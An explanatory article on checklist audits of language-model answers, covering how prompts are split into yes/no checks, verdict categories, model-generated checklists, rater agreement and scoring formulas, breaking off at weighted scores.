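# Checklist audits of language-model answers: checking format, numeric and content requirements one by one

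## What is a checklist audit, and what does it report?

A checklist audit is a way to check a language model's answer against each requirement in the user's request. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Prompts often ask for several things at once, such as a particular layout, a particular length and specific points to cover. The auditor lists these requirements, turns each into a yes/no question and checks the answer against it. The audit reports what the answer got right, what it left out and what it attempted but got wrong. Researchers use these results to compare models, and developers use them to find faults in a product or to train the next version of a model.

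A *requirement* is something the prompt explicitly asks of the answer, such as a format, a number or a point to cover. A *check* is one yes/no question that tests one requirement, and a *checklist* is all the checks for one prompt. A *verdict* is the result the auditor records for one check. Papers on the subject variously call a check an item, a criterion or a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "rubric" for the whole set of criteria. It calls a yes/no criterion "atomic" because the person or model applying it decides only whether something is so, not how much.

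Code, a second language model or a person can decide whether an answer passes a check. A *checker program* is code that applies a fixed rule, such as searching the answer for a certain word. A *judge* is a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and decides. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, compares the three methods. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it rejects valid variations that its author did not foresee. A judge can handle free text and nuance, but it costs more than code, may give different verdicts on different runs, and needs calibration against human graders. Human graders are the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive.

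The obvious alternative to a checklist is a single overall grade, but a grade can hide what is wrong with an answer. *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches, using a five-point scale for the human graders' overall grades. On that scale, a 4 means that the answer is mostly accurate but may contain slight errors or omit minor details, and a 3 means that it lacks critical details or includes inaccuracies. Someone who sees a 3 can't tell whether the answer left something out or got something wrong, or where the problem is.

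Another common method is to compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, so the grader doesn't need a scale. However, Qin and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. The chosen answer may also have ignored half of the prompt, and if both answers leave out the same point, the comparison may not reveal it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) add in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that there is often no second answer to compare with.

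The same study also gives reason not to expect too much of checklists. It compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended work, including student essays and biology answers, against expert scores. Using one rubric with one overall score came closest to the experts, and splitting the criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. This matters less to someone who wants to know what to fix than to someone who wants only the score, since even an accurate 3 out of 5 does not locate the fault. In favor of checklists, Qin and colleagues found that graders agreed with one another more often on yes/no questions than on the five-point scale.

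### One prompt, eight checks

InFoBench, a benchmark built by Qin and colleagues, has 500 prompts with 2,250 yes/no questions. One of its harder prompts asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with the word CUSTOMER and the customer's number, and a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points must follow the reviews. This prompt has eight questions.

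The following answer is an invention, for illustration only. No model wrote it.

> CUSTOMER 1: The bed was so comfortable that I slept through my alarm.
>
> CUSTOMER 2: Breakfast was fresh, and the waiter kept the coffee coming.
>
> CUSTOMER 3: Our room was spotless and looked out over the harbour.
>
> CUSTOMER 4: The night porter found us a cot at midnight and even smiled about it.
>
> CUSTOMER 5: I have not had a better stay in this city for the price.
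>
> CUSTOMER 6: The air conditioning rattled until morning.
>
> CUSTOMER 7: The shower never ran warm. I complained twice and nobody came.
>
> CUSTOMER 8: The hotel charged me for a minibar that I never opened.
>
> CUSTOMER 9: The walls are so thin that I could follow my neighbour's television.
>
> CUSTOMER 10: Check-in took fifty minutes with only two of us in the queue.

An audit of this answer, with the eight questions in shortened form, comes out as follows.

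| Check | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there hotel reviews? | Ten comments on hotel stays | Confirmed |
| 2. Are there exactly ten, from ten customers? | The numbers run from 1 to 10 and none repeats | Confirmed |
| 3. Is each review one sentence long? | CUSTOMER 7 has a second sentence, "I complained twice and nobody came." | Wrong |
| 4. Are five positive and five negative? | Customers 1 to 5 praise the hotel, 6 to 10 complain | Confirmed |
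| 5. Does each begin with CUSTOMER and a number? | All ten do | Confirmed |
| 6. Does a summary follow the reviews? | The answer stops after CUSTOMER 10 | Missed |
| 7. Is the summary two sentences long? | There is no summary to count | Not applicable; depends on check 6 |
| 8. Does it capture the sentiment and key points? | There is no summary to read | Not applicable; depends on check 6 |

The answer fails check 3 because one of its ten reviews is longer than one sentence, even though the other nine obey the limit. Qin and colleagues use this question to explain their rule that even a minor deviation counts as a failure.

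The middle column lets somebody else inspect the audit. Audits differ widely in whether the judge must explain its verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that requires the judge to give a reason for every verdict. The judge in *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark for web search in several languages, also adds a brief explanation. In *RefineBench* (2025), which measures how well models improve a first draft, the judge's instructions forbid explanations. A stated reason may not be the real basis for a verdict, because a model may construct its explanation after the fact, as Rao and Callison-Burch caution. A sentence copied from the answer is safer evidence, because a reader can check it against the original. Check 3 has such a sentence, but check 6 has nothing to copy, so anyone who doubts that verdict has to reread the whole answer.

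An audit also checks only what the prompt asks for, so an answer can pass every check and still be poor. The prompt doesn't require the reviews to be believable or entertaining, so no check tests for either. Qin and colleagues list truthfulness and harmlessness among the things their benchmark leaves out.

### Missed, wrong, not applicable and cannot tell

*Confirmed* means that the answer meets the requirement, *missed* means that nothing in the answer addresses it, and *wrong* means that the answer attempts it and fails. Checks 3 and 6 are both failures, but fixing check 3 means shortening a review, while fixing check 6 means writing two new sentences. The two kinds of failure also differ in how hard they are to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a judge of AI-written clinical notes scored 0.89 on content that was present but 0.556 on omissions, where a coin flip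 would score 0.5.

Few benchmarks distinguish between ignoring a requirement and meeting it inexactly. One exception is *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), which told models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 prescribed words. A program recorded an omission if a word was absent and a modification if the model had used a closely related word, such as "strategic" for "strategy". With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout made almost 35 omissions for every modification. The ratio was much lower for o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer. A single count of failures would have hidden this difference.

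However, an audit needs a rule to distinguish missed words from wrong ones, and that rule can misclassify them. The program of Jaroslawicz and colleagues counts a modification if it finds at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. "Strategic" passes that test. They also give "accountable" in place of "accountability" as an example of a modification, but it matches only the first nine of the required word's fourteen letters. Applied literally, the rule would count it as an omission.

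Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, make a similar but not identical distinction between omission, where a model ignores part of a request, and misinterpretation, where it responds to something the request does not contain. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for explorers from Spain, and the model offers Magellan, noting that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. They call this an omission because, in their view, the model dropped the condition "from Spain". An auditor would mark the condition "wrong", because the answer plainly addresses it but fails to meet it. Their labels diagnose what happened inside the model, whereas an audit verdict describes only the text of the answer, which is easier to establish.

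Two further verdicts cover cases where neither yes nor no fits well. *Not applicable* means that the thing the check is about does not exist. *Cannot tell* means that whoever decides the check lacks the evidence or knowledge to do so. W3C's *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026), a standard for testing whether people with disabilities can use a web page, also separates these verdicts from failure. Its five outcomes are passed, failed, inapplicable, cantTell and untested. For example, a rule about images is inapplicable to a page that has none.

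The hotel answer's missing summary is a more serious omission than the page's missing images, because the prompt required a summary and nobody required images. By the letter of the definition, checks 7 and 8 are missed as well, and an auditor could reasonably record them that way. This would count one omission three times, but otherwise skipping the hard parts of a task could reduce the number of checks that apply. Either convention is acceptable if the audit states which one it follows, since the choice changes the score.

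Qin and colleagues instruct their judge, GPT-4, to respond NO if the text lacks the information needed to answer a question, for instance if the question concerns the second sentence of a text that has only one. GPT-4 did not always follow this instruction. In one case, the prompt was for five first-date ideas with an estimated cost for each. The answer gave no estimates, so GPT-4 should have responded NO when asked whether the ideas suited different budgets, but it responded YES. This error is a *false pass*, in which the auditor records a check as confirmed although the answer does not meet the requirement. The opposite error is a *false fail*, a verdict of missed or wrong on a requirement that the answer does meet.

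A verdict of "cannot tell" means that the checker could not judge whether the answer meets a requirement. Qin and colleagues let the crowd workers they hired to answer the same questions choose UNKNOWN, and left those responses out of the count. In one example from the workers' guidelines, a prompt asks for five adjectives, at least three of them from Latin. There is a correct verdict, but not everyone knows enough etymology to reach it. Rao and Callison-Burch's software includes the verdict CANNOT_ASSESS and lets the user decide whether such a check drops out of the score, counts as zero, earns partial credit or counts as a failure.

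*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), which describes a method for training models, instead tells its judge to answer "No" whenever the evidence is ambiguous or the judge is uncertain. Suppose CUSTOMER 5 had written "The hotel was exactly what I expected," which may or may not be praise. A judge following this instruction would mark check 4 as failed, and a reader of the results would blame the answer when the judge was only unsure.

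Most published benchmarks record only yes or no. The judge in *MARCA* marks each item as satisfied or not satisfied. The human annotators of *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of judges themselves, choose between "Followed" and "Not Followed". Hao and colleagues, though interested in omission, still score each condition as met or unmet. The format works at scale. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. But the format loses information. In InFoBench, a NO covers both an answer that fails a requirement and an answer that says nothing relevant to it. The hotel audit above would be reduced to four YES and four NO, with the same NO for the overlong review, the absent summary and the two checks that depend on that summary.

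### Format, number and coverage

Qin and colleagues sort their questions into five types: content, format, number, style and linguistic rules. A question can belong to as many as three types. Content, format and number make up 88% of the labels (2,608 of 2,966) and matter most for an audit. "Coverage" is a more exact name for content, because a content question is about whether the answer deals with a point at all.

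*Format* requirements concern the shape of the answer. Check 5, on the CUSTOMER prefix, is one, and a program can find the evidence for it in the characters. *Number* requirements, such as checks 2, 3 and 7, set a quantity, so the checker has to count the right units. They are rare in simple requests. The easier half of InFoBench has only 8 number labels, while the harder half has 411. *Coverage* requirements name what the answer has to contain, such as the reviews, the summary and the key points in checks 1, 6 and 8. The checker has to search the whole answer for something that may not be there.

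Check 4 requires both counting and judgment. A program can easily count to five, but somebody first has to read each review and decide whether the customer was happy.

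## How is an instruction turned into checks, and does splitting help?

InFoBench supplied the eight checks in the hotel audit. For most prompts, the auditor has to write the checks, and a mistake in one can distort the verdict on every answer to that prompt.

*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of instruction following in six languages, includes an example of the work involved. A user wants an explanation of Fermat's Last Theorem, set in an interview with a famous mathematician and laid out as a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on various aspects. The explanation should be concise, with no more than three sentences. The checklist for this prompt, slightly shortened, has five checks:

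1. Does the answer explain Fermat's Last Theorem?
2. Is the explanation set in an interview with a renowned mathematician?
3. Does the answer use a FAQ template to address various aspects?
4. Is the explanation concise?
5. Is it at most three sentences long?

The auditor begins by marking every explicit requirement in the prompt, then splits any phrase that contains more than one. Here, the request for a concise explanation of at most three sentences becomes checks 4 and 5, because an answer can consist of three very long sentences. The auditor could also split check 3, since an answer can use the FAQ layout and cover only one aspect. (Whether one answer can meet all five requirements is a separate problem.)

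Each check needs to be worded so that "yes" means the answer meets the requirement. For a prohibition such as "Don't mention urban legends", the check should be "Does the answer avoid urban legends?" and not "Does the answer mention urban legends?" Scores usually count the yeses, so the second wording would reward an answer for breaking the rule.

Next, the auditor removes duplicates, because a requirement with two checks counts twice in the score. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements published ways of writing checklists, can find questions with similar meanings and have a language model merge them. But removing duplicates can conflict with splitting. In an example from Li and colleagues' guidelines, a user asks for a "short, concise summary" of a paper, and the recommended checklist tests "short" and "concise" separately. A rambling summary would fail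 both checks for what is arguably one fault.

Finally, the auditor marks which checks depend on others. Li and colleagues want checks that a judge can decide independently, but some prompts don't allow this. Their summary example includes a check on whether the summary is based on the paper's abstract, which makes no sense if the answer contains no summary. Qin and colleagues put their questions to GPT-4 one after another and kept its earlier answers in view, so it could take into account that something was missing. *Ask, Don't Judge* presents a method in which the judge decides each yes/no question independently. An early mistake then can't influence later verdicts, but the judge has to detect the missing summary again each time.

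### Who writes the checks?

For InFoBench, a subject expert wrote the checks for each prompt, and a second expert reviewed them until both agreed that the checks were clear and that each tested one thing. The easier prompts averaged 2.7 checks and the harder ones 6.3. Writing checks this way is slow, which Qin and colleagues give as the reason they could not make the benchmark much larger.

Most later projects have a language model write the checks. Zhou and Tan sort the ways of doing this into five strategies.

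| Strategy | What the model derives the checks from | One checklist for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The prompt, sometimes with a reference answer | Each prompt |
| Contrastive | Differences between better and worse answers to the prompt | Each prompt |
| Inductive | Reviewers' comments or other feedback on many texts | A whole dataset |
| Deductive | Qualities that experts define in advance, such as fluency | A whole dataset |
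| Interactive | Records of people and models thinking aloud while they evaluate | A whole dataset |

An audit of explicit requirements needs a direct or contrastive checklist, because a checklist for a whole dataset can't include a demand that only one user made. Dataset-wide checklists work better for general qualities. Zhou and Tan tried four of the strategies on 100 authors' replies to peer reviewers, where no prompt sets out what a good reply must contain. Only the inductive and deductive checklists were statistically significant predictors of whether the reviewer changed the paper's rating.

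TICK (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) is a direct method that needs one call to a model. The model receives the user's prompt, several examples and a limit of two to eight checks. The limit keeps checklists short, but a prompt with twelve requirements won't fit. Models also don't always stay within the limit. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reused the TICK prompt without its examples, and GPT-4o wrote up to ten checks.

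Li and colleagues also use a single call to GPT-4o, but with stricter instructions. The model may extract only what the prompt's wording states and must tie each check to a specific part of the prompt. GPT-4o had invented most of the requirements and then incorporated them into the prompts. Li and colleagues extracted the checks from the finished prompts instead of reusing GPT-4o's original list, because some items on the list contained two requirements and incorporating them into a prompt sometimes changed their meaning.

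In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes an answer fail. They find requirements with a contrastive method, in which four small models of different sizes first answer the prompt. A much larger model then reads these answers, which vary in quality, writes checks for all the ways they could fail, and weights each check from 0 to 100 by importance. The idea is that a model that sees only the prompt may do little more than turn the prompt's phrases into questions, whereas flawed answers show what can go wrong.

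To test whether the extra step helped, Viswanathan and colleagues compared direct and contrastive checklists on InFoBench prompts. They inspected the checklists for 50 easy prompts themselves and preferred the contrastive ones for 56% of prompts and the direct ones for 38%. The biggest difference was in atomicity (whether each check tests a single thing), on which the contrastive checklists scored 90 and the direct ones 68. GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500 prompts, and its ratings also favored the contrastive ones overall, by 51% to 41%.

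The two evaluations disagree on comprehensiveness, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe their trends as consistent. The contrastive checklists were more comprehensive than the direct ones in the manual inspection (82 against 74) but less so in GPT-4o's ratings (65 against 69). GPT-4o also gave both kinds about 99 for atomicity, although people had found many compound checks among the direct ones. The two evaluations cover different sets of prompts, which may account for part of the gap. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on a model alone to find the checks that need splitting.

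Zhou and Tan tested their own versions of TICK and the contrastive method on 100 pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 applied them. With TICK, the better answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, and the rest were ties. With the contrastive method, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. A difference of five pairs is too small to say which method is better. The test also doesn't show that either method helps, because Zhou and Tan did not run GPT-5 without a checklist for comparison.

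### Faulty checks

When a check tests two things, the reader can't tell from a NO which one failed. For example, one requirement that GPT-4o invented for XIFBench was to keep a "neutral but informative tone". If one check covers both, a NO could mean that the text was biased or that it was empty. Expert review does not catch every such check. The second hotel check, for example, tests both the number of reviews and the number of customers, so an answer with nine reviews gets the same NO as one with ten reviews from nine customers.

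Viswanathan and colleagues aim for atomic checks, yet they add one compound check to every checklist. It tests whether the answer addresses the request without off-topic material and whether its tone suits the context. They added it because models they trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. This is a good reason for the check, but two separate checks would have served the same purpose and shown which requirement an answer failed.

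Sometimes the writer of a checklist adds a requirement that the user didn't ask for. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks only which color goes best with teal. "Coral" is a complete answer, but an audit that checks whether the answer explains the choice would mark it as a failure.

Contrastive checklists seem prone to this fault. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist tests whether the answer explains this, flows logically, covers several effects, leaves out irrelevant information and is concise. The last four are reasonable requirements, but the user didn't ask for them, so an audit that includes them no longer measures only what the user asked for.

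A checklist can also contain an answer that the model worked out while writing it. Furuhashi and colleagues tried a method that tells the model to consider possible answers as it writes the checks. For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, the method produced a check on whether the answer reaches 4x + 5. This is more precise than a check on whether the derivative is correct, and easier for a weak judge to apply. But if the model that wrote the checklist had got the derivative wrong, every correct answer would have failed the check.

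Forgotten requirements are harder to notice than invented ones, which a reader can see in the checklist and object to. In another example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for information, "as a journalist covering border news", on whether the US border with Canada is open. If the checklist covers only the border, an answer that ignores the journalist's perspective gets a perfect score, and nobody who reads the verdicts would suspect a problem.

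Li and colleagues measured how often their method makes such mistakes. Two annotators examined the checklists for 60 prompts, and an objection from either one counted as a fault. Of the checks, 99.8% were explicit in the prompt and 95.9% were atomic. Only 93.3% of the checklists were complete; the other four each lacked at least one requirement. This last figure is not directly comparable with the first two, because it counts whole checklists, and one gap makes a checklist incomplete. The instructions to GPT-4o help to explain the pattern, because they require a phrase in the prompt for every check, which prevents invented checks. To prevent omissions, the auditor also has to find a check for every phrase in the prompt.

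Vague words are a different problem, because the fault may lie in the prompt. One of the easier InFoBench prompts asks for a questionnaire "to help hotel guests write hotel reviews", and one of its three checks is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to agree on what "helpful" means. Splitting the prompt into three checks isolates the vague word but does not make it clearer. The auditor can substitute a more definite check, such as whether the questionnaire covers the room and the staff, but that would invent a requirement. It may be better to keep the original check and note that its verdict is a matter of opinion.

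*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of model-written explanations of software failures, shows how much such words matter. Three judges and twelve people assessed 24 explanations. Judges and people agreed in 74% to 88% of cases on whether an explanation gave the cause of a failure and a way to act on it, but in about 58% on whether it was brief enough. The human raters were not unanimous about the brevity of any explanation, so the judges had no settled opinion to match. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations as brief.

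Disagreement between a person and a model can help an auditor find checks that need rewording. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) compared a person's answers with those of several models on each question of GRoLTS, a checklist for appraising published studies. Agreement ranged from about 10% on one question to almost 100% on others, and the researchers revised questions where it was consistently low. On a yes/no question, a model that guessed at random would agree about half the time. Agreement of 10% therefore suggests that the models consistently understood the question differently from the person, though it does not show which reading was intended. Better wording may fix this.

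### Should a checklist include what the user did not say?

Users leave a lot unsaid, either because they think it obvious or because they don't know enough about the task to ask for it. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding these implicit criteria, which it defines as criteria that the user did not state but that are specific to the prompt and desirable. For example, an academic talk on coffee and research productivity should have a compelling opening, clear research questions and a takeaway, even if the user who wants help drafting it doesn't ask for them.

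Their system searches the web for such criteria, as a beginner might. A model first turns the prompt into general questions, such as what the key components of an academic talk are, and searches for pages that answer them. It scores the pages for expertise and relevance and keeps the best five for each question. It then extracts the advice, combines it into one list, rewrites the list to fit the user's prompt and ranks the results.

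Wadhwa and colleagues compared these criteria from the web with checks that a model had derived from the prompt alone. Human raters scored each criterion's usefulness from 1 to 3 and noted whether it was obvious from the prompt. Average usefulness was 2.94 for the checks from the prompt and 2.46 for the criteria from the web. The raters judged 96% of the checks from the prompt obvious, compared with 58% of the criteria from the web. The criteria from the web were also harder to meet, as GPT-4o's first drafts satisfied 57% of them and 79% of the checks from the prompt.

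The strongest argument for including implicit criteria is how much a checklist derived only from the prompt leaves out. Wadhwa and colleagues took criteria that people had written or approved for three sets of writing tasks and had a model check whether each one appeared in the generated lists. Checks derived from the prompt covered only 28% of the criteria on average, and only 4% for a set of creative writing tasks with criteria from experts. The full system, which combines criteria from the web with criteria proposed by a model, covered 74%. Most of that gain does not require a web search, since a model asked only to propose 60 criteria covered 69%.

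Longer lists also contain more dubious criteria. For a financial report, the web search produced a criterion requiring charts of the data. Wadhwa and colleagues call it valid but out of scope, because the models they tested could not draw charts. Even a sensible implicit criterion changes what a verdict means. If an audit marks the criterion "compelling opening" as "missed", the reader will assume that the answer left out part of the request, even though the user never mentioned an opening.

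Implicit criteria therefore belong in a separate list with a separate score. A reader can then use the explicit list alone to check whether the model followed instructions, and both lists to judge whether the talk is any good.

### Does splitting improve judgment?

Qin and colleagues tested whether people agree more when they use checks. Three experts in language processing assessed the answers of five models to 50 prompts, half of them easy and half hard. Each expert graded an answer from 1 to 5 before going through the checks, so that the checks could not influence the grade.

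To compare the two methods, Qin and colleagues converted both into rankings. They took two models' answers to the same prompt and recorded whether an expert had scored the first higher, the second higher or both the same. With the checklist, an answer's score was the share of checks that it passed. Five models make ten pairs per prompt, or 500 in all. Qin and colleagues then measured how often the three experts agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

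κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the experts agreed no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. Kappa was 0.284 with grades and 0.532 with checks, a rise from "fair" to "moderate" agreement by the usual labels. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of the pairs, for instance, these values would correspond to actual agreement on about 57% and 72%. Kappa rose more on the easy prompts (by 0.30) than on the hard ones (by 0.19), although Qin and colleagues describe the benefit as particularly strong for hard prompts.

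One likely reason for the improvement is that checks leave the experts less to decide. Two experts may both notice that a hotel review is too long, but one takes off a whole grade and the other nothing. With a checklist, both record one failed check, and the formula determines how much to deduct. This makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because three experts can agree on every check in a list that leaves out the most important requirement. The experts had also read and graded every answer once before they began on the checks, which may have helped them agree.

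Checks also seem to make models agree more. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits general qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions and uses the share of yeses as the score. This increased the average agreement between different judges by 0.45 and reduced the variation in their scores. When Zhou and Tan applied their own version of the method to 100 summaries, its scores correlated with experts' ratings at between 0.54 for relevance and 0.81 for fluency (1 would be perfect). Again, they had no comparison without a checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues report that Cook and colleagues, in their work on TICK, found that a model's evaluations matched human ones better when it used checklists it had generated itself.

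Li and colleagues report what looks like the largest benefit from splitting. GPT-4o's verdicts on individual checks matched human judgment in 94.7% of cases, against 60.9% when it graded whole answers from 1 to 10. But this comparison favors the checks. Li and colleagues counted any grade above 5 as meaning the answer met every requirement, although GPT-4o may well have given a 7 to an answer with an obvious fault. The annotators also saw GPT-4o's verdicts and comments before deciding whether to agree, which makes agreement more likely.

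A single check is also easier to judge correctly than a whole answer. If a judge is right about each check 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five checks on an answer right about 76% of the time. So part of the gap comes from comparing single checks with whole answers.

Furuhashi and colleagues ran a broader test and got much less favorable results. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways: with a basic prompt, with the TICK prompt, with the method that considers possible answers, with half as many checks, with one and a half times as many checks, and by criticizing and revising its own list. Eight judges, from small open models to GPT-4o, then used the checklists to choose the better answer in 885 pairs that people had already judged, and to grade 250 answers from 1 to 5.

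One experiment used checklists only where the judge seemed unsure. Each judge first evaluated an answer or pair of answers ten times without a checklist. If its verdicts varied by more than a set amount, it evaluated the case again with a checklist. This produced statistically significant gains in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges compared pairs, but none when they graded single answers.

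The 20 gains are too many to be chance, which would produce two or three at the 95% confidence level that Furuhashi and colleagues used. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B improved with all six kinds of checklist, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges did not improve significantly with any. The choice of judge therefore mattered more than how the checklist was written. Size does not explain the pattern, since the judges without significant gains included a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is larger than Gemma-2-9B.

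### Why the results differ

Qin and colleagues measured whether people who use the same checks agree with one another, and Lee and colleagues measured the same for models. Furuhashi and colleagues instead measured whether a model that uses checks agrees better with people who did not use them. Checks could make judges consistent with one another and still fail to reproduce somebody's overall impression.

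The human grades are another part of the explanation. For the grading task, Furuhashi and colleagues used InFoBench's grades from 1 to 5. Qin and colleagues' experts had reached a kappa of only 0.284 on this kind of grade. The correlation between the experts was 0.353 on the easy prompts and 0.519 on the hard ones. Furuhashi and colleagues averaged the three grades and rounded the result, but an average of conflicting opinions is still an unreliable standard, so a judge could become more accurate without agreeing with it more closely. By contrast, people had agreed on the better answer in most of the pairs, with agreement above 90% in the original dataset, and checklists helped on these pairs.

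This doesn't prove that human disagreement caused the difference. Choosing between two answers is a different task from grading one, and 250 answers give less statistical power than 885 pairs. But the individual checks also suggest that the human grades contributed to it. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checks one at a time to see which ones made a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, agree less with the human evaluations. In the checklists that had reduced agreement, about 40% of the checks had this effect. They then read the checks that reduced agreement most and found that more than 85% were reasonable. Of these reasonable checks, 77% overlapped with checks that people had written, so people had considered these points worth checking but had not consistently applied them when grading.

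Some of the checks were bad, however. One prompt shows a line of code and asks which programming language it is in. The human grade for the answer was 5 out of 5, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the same grade without a checklist. The generated checklist tested whether the answer recognized a particular function as typical of C and whether it recognized the syntax of the condition. The user had asked for neither, and an answer that just names C would fail both. With this checklist, Qwen2.5-7B's grade no longer matched the human one.

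How the verdicts on individual checks are combined also matters. In InFoBench and CheckEval, a formula turns them into a score. In Furuhashi and colleagues' study, the judges marked each check and then chose an overall verdict, so they could give a failed check little weight or ignore it. The same judges were also a strong baseline without a checklist, because they wrote out their reasoning first and the researchers combined ten attempts. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that a judge working this way may already consider much of what a checklist would cover.

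## How do verdicts become a score?

A list of verdicts can be enough for an audit of one answer. But the verdicts have to be turned into a number to compare models over hundreds of prompts, or to let software decide whether to accept an answer. The simplest formulas count a confirmed check as 1 and any other check as 0, but even these can give quite different results for the same verdicts.

Suppose a model answers two prompts. The first has two checks, and the answer passes both. The second has eight, and the answer passes four. In the table, m is the number of checks for an answer, c is the number confirmed, and N is the number of answers.

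| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level pass rate | sum of c / sum of m | (2 + 4) / (2 + 8) = 0.60 |
| Average per-answer rate | sum of (c / m) / N | (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 |
| All-pass rate | number of answers with c = m / N | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |

Qin and colleagues score InFoBench by the item-level pass rate, which they call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR). *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese prompts, reports the other two measures.

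The item-level rate gives every check the same weight, so prompts with longer checklists count for more. The harder half of InFoBench has 248 of the 500 prompts but 1,560 of the 2,250 checks, so it carries 69% of the weight. Averaging per-answer rates would lower that share to just under 50%, because every prompt would have the same weight. One check on a two-check prompt would then count four times as much as one check on an eight-check prompt.

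The all-pass rate falls quickly as checklists get longer. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass every check on a two-item list 81% of the time and on an eight-item list 43% of the time. On the harder half of CFBench, GPT-4o had an average per-answer rate of 0.816 and an all-pass rate of 0.438. More than half of its answers therefore had at least one fault, which the average alone doesn't show.

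The choice of formula can also change a ranking. On the full CFBench, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on the average per-answer rate (0.890 to 0.886) but lost on the all-pass rate (0.648 to 0.653). Both gaps are small, so the two models are probably about equally good.

### Checks that depend on other checks

The hotel answer passes four checks and fails two. The other two checks depend on the missing summary. The answer scores 4/8 = 0.50 if the auditor counts those two as failures, or 4/6 = 0.67 if the auditor leaves them out.

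Leaving dependent checks out of the score can reward omissions. If the answer had ended with a rambling three-sentence summary that left out the complaints, it would pass check 6 and fail checks 7 and 8, for a score of 5/8 = 0.63. An answer with no summary would score higher than that if checks 7 and 8 were left out. Counting them as failures gives a more sensible order, because the answer with no summary then scores only 0.50.

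Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, chose the stricter rule for their benchmark, ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts and 5,306 yes/no questions. A program or a judge first decides each question separately. A "yes" then stands only if every question it depends on also has a "yes":

final verdict = own verdict AND the verdicts on all checks it depends on

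A dependent check that fails in this way still counts in the denominator of the final score, which is the share of checklist items the answer passes. The hotel answer scores 0.50.

Two kinds of prompt create these dependencies. In a *selection*, the model must choose between branches. For example, a prompt asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. An answer that takes the wrong branch fails all the checks on the correct branch. In a *chain*, the model performs several tasks in order, and every check on a later task depends on the checks on the task before it.

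The rule for chains can be harsh. If we treated the hotel prompt as a chain, with the reviews as the first task and the summary as the second, one overlong review would make the whole summary fail too. An answer with only that fault would drop from 7/8 = 0.88 to 4/8 = 0.50, the same score as an answer with no summary. The rule makes sense when a later step builds on an earlier result, such as a conclusion that relies on a wrong calculation. But a reader can still use the summary if CUSTOMER 7's review is one sentence too long, so it's better to record which individual checks depend on each other.

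Wen and colleagues tested whether their dependency rule brings scores closer to human opinion. People compared 500 pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Scores matched their judgments on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it. A single grade from 1 to 10 matched on 51.2%. The rule therefore improved agreement by four percentage points, or only 20 pairs.

It can also be reasonable to drop a check that doesn't apply to the task. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build financial spreadsheets, has 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. When a criterion doesn't apply, its weight goes to the other criteria in its category. This doesn't reward a model for leaving things out of its answer, because only the task determines which criteria apply.

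### Weights, priorities and penalties

So far, every requirement has counted equally, so an answer can score well even if it fails the most important one. Suppose a user wants a dinner recipe without peanuts because a guest is allergic. The recipe should also serve six, take less than 40 minutes, give amounts in grams, number the steps, suggest a side dish and end with a shopping list. If a model writes a recipe with peanut sauce that meets the other six requirements, the recipe scores 6/7, or about 0.86.

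The obvious remedy is to give important requirements more weight:

weighted score = weights of the confirmed checks / weights of all checks

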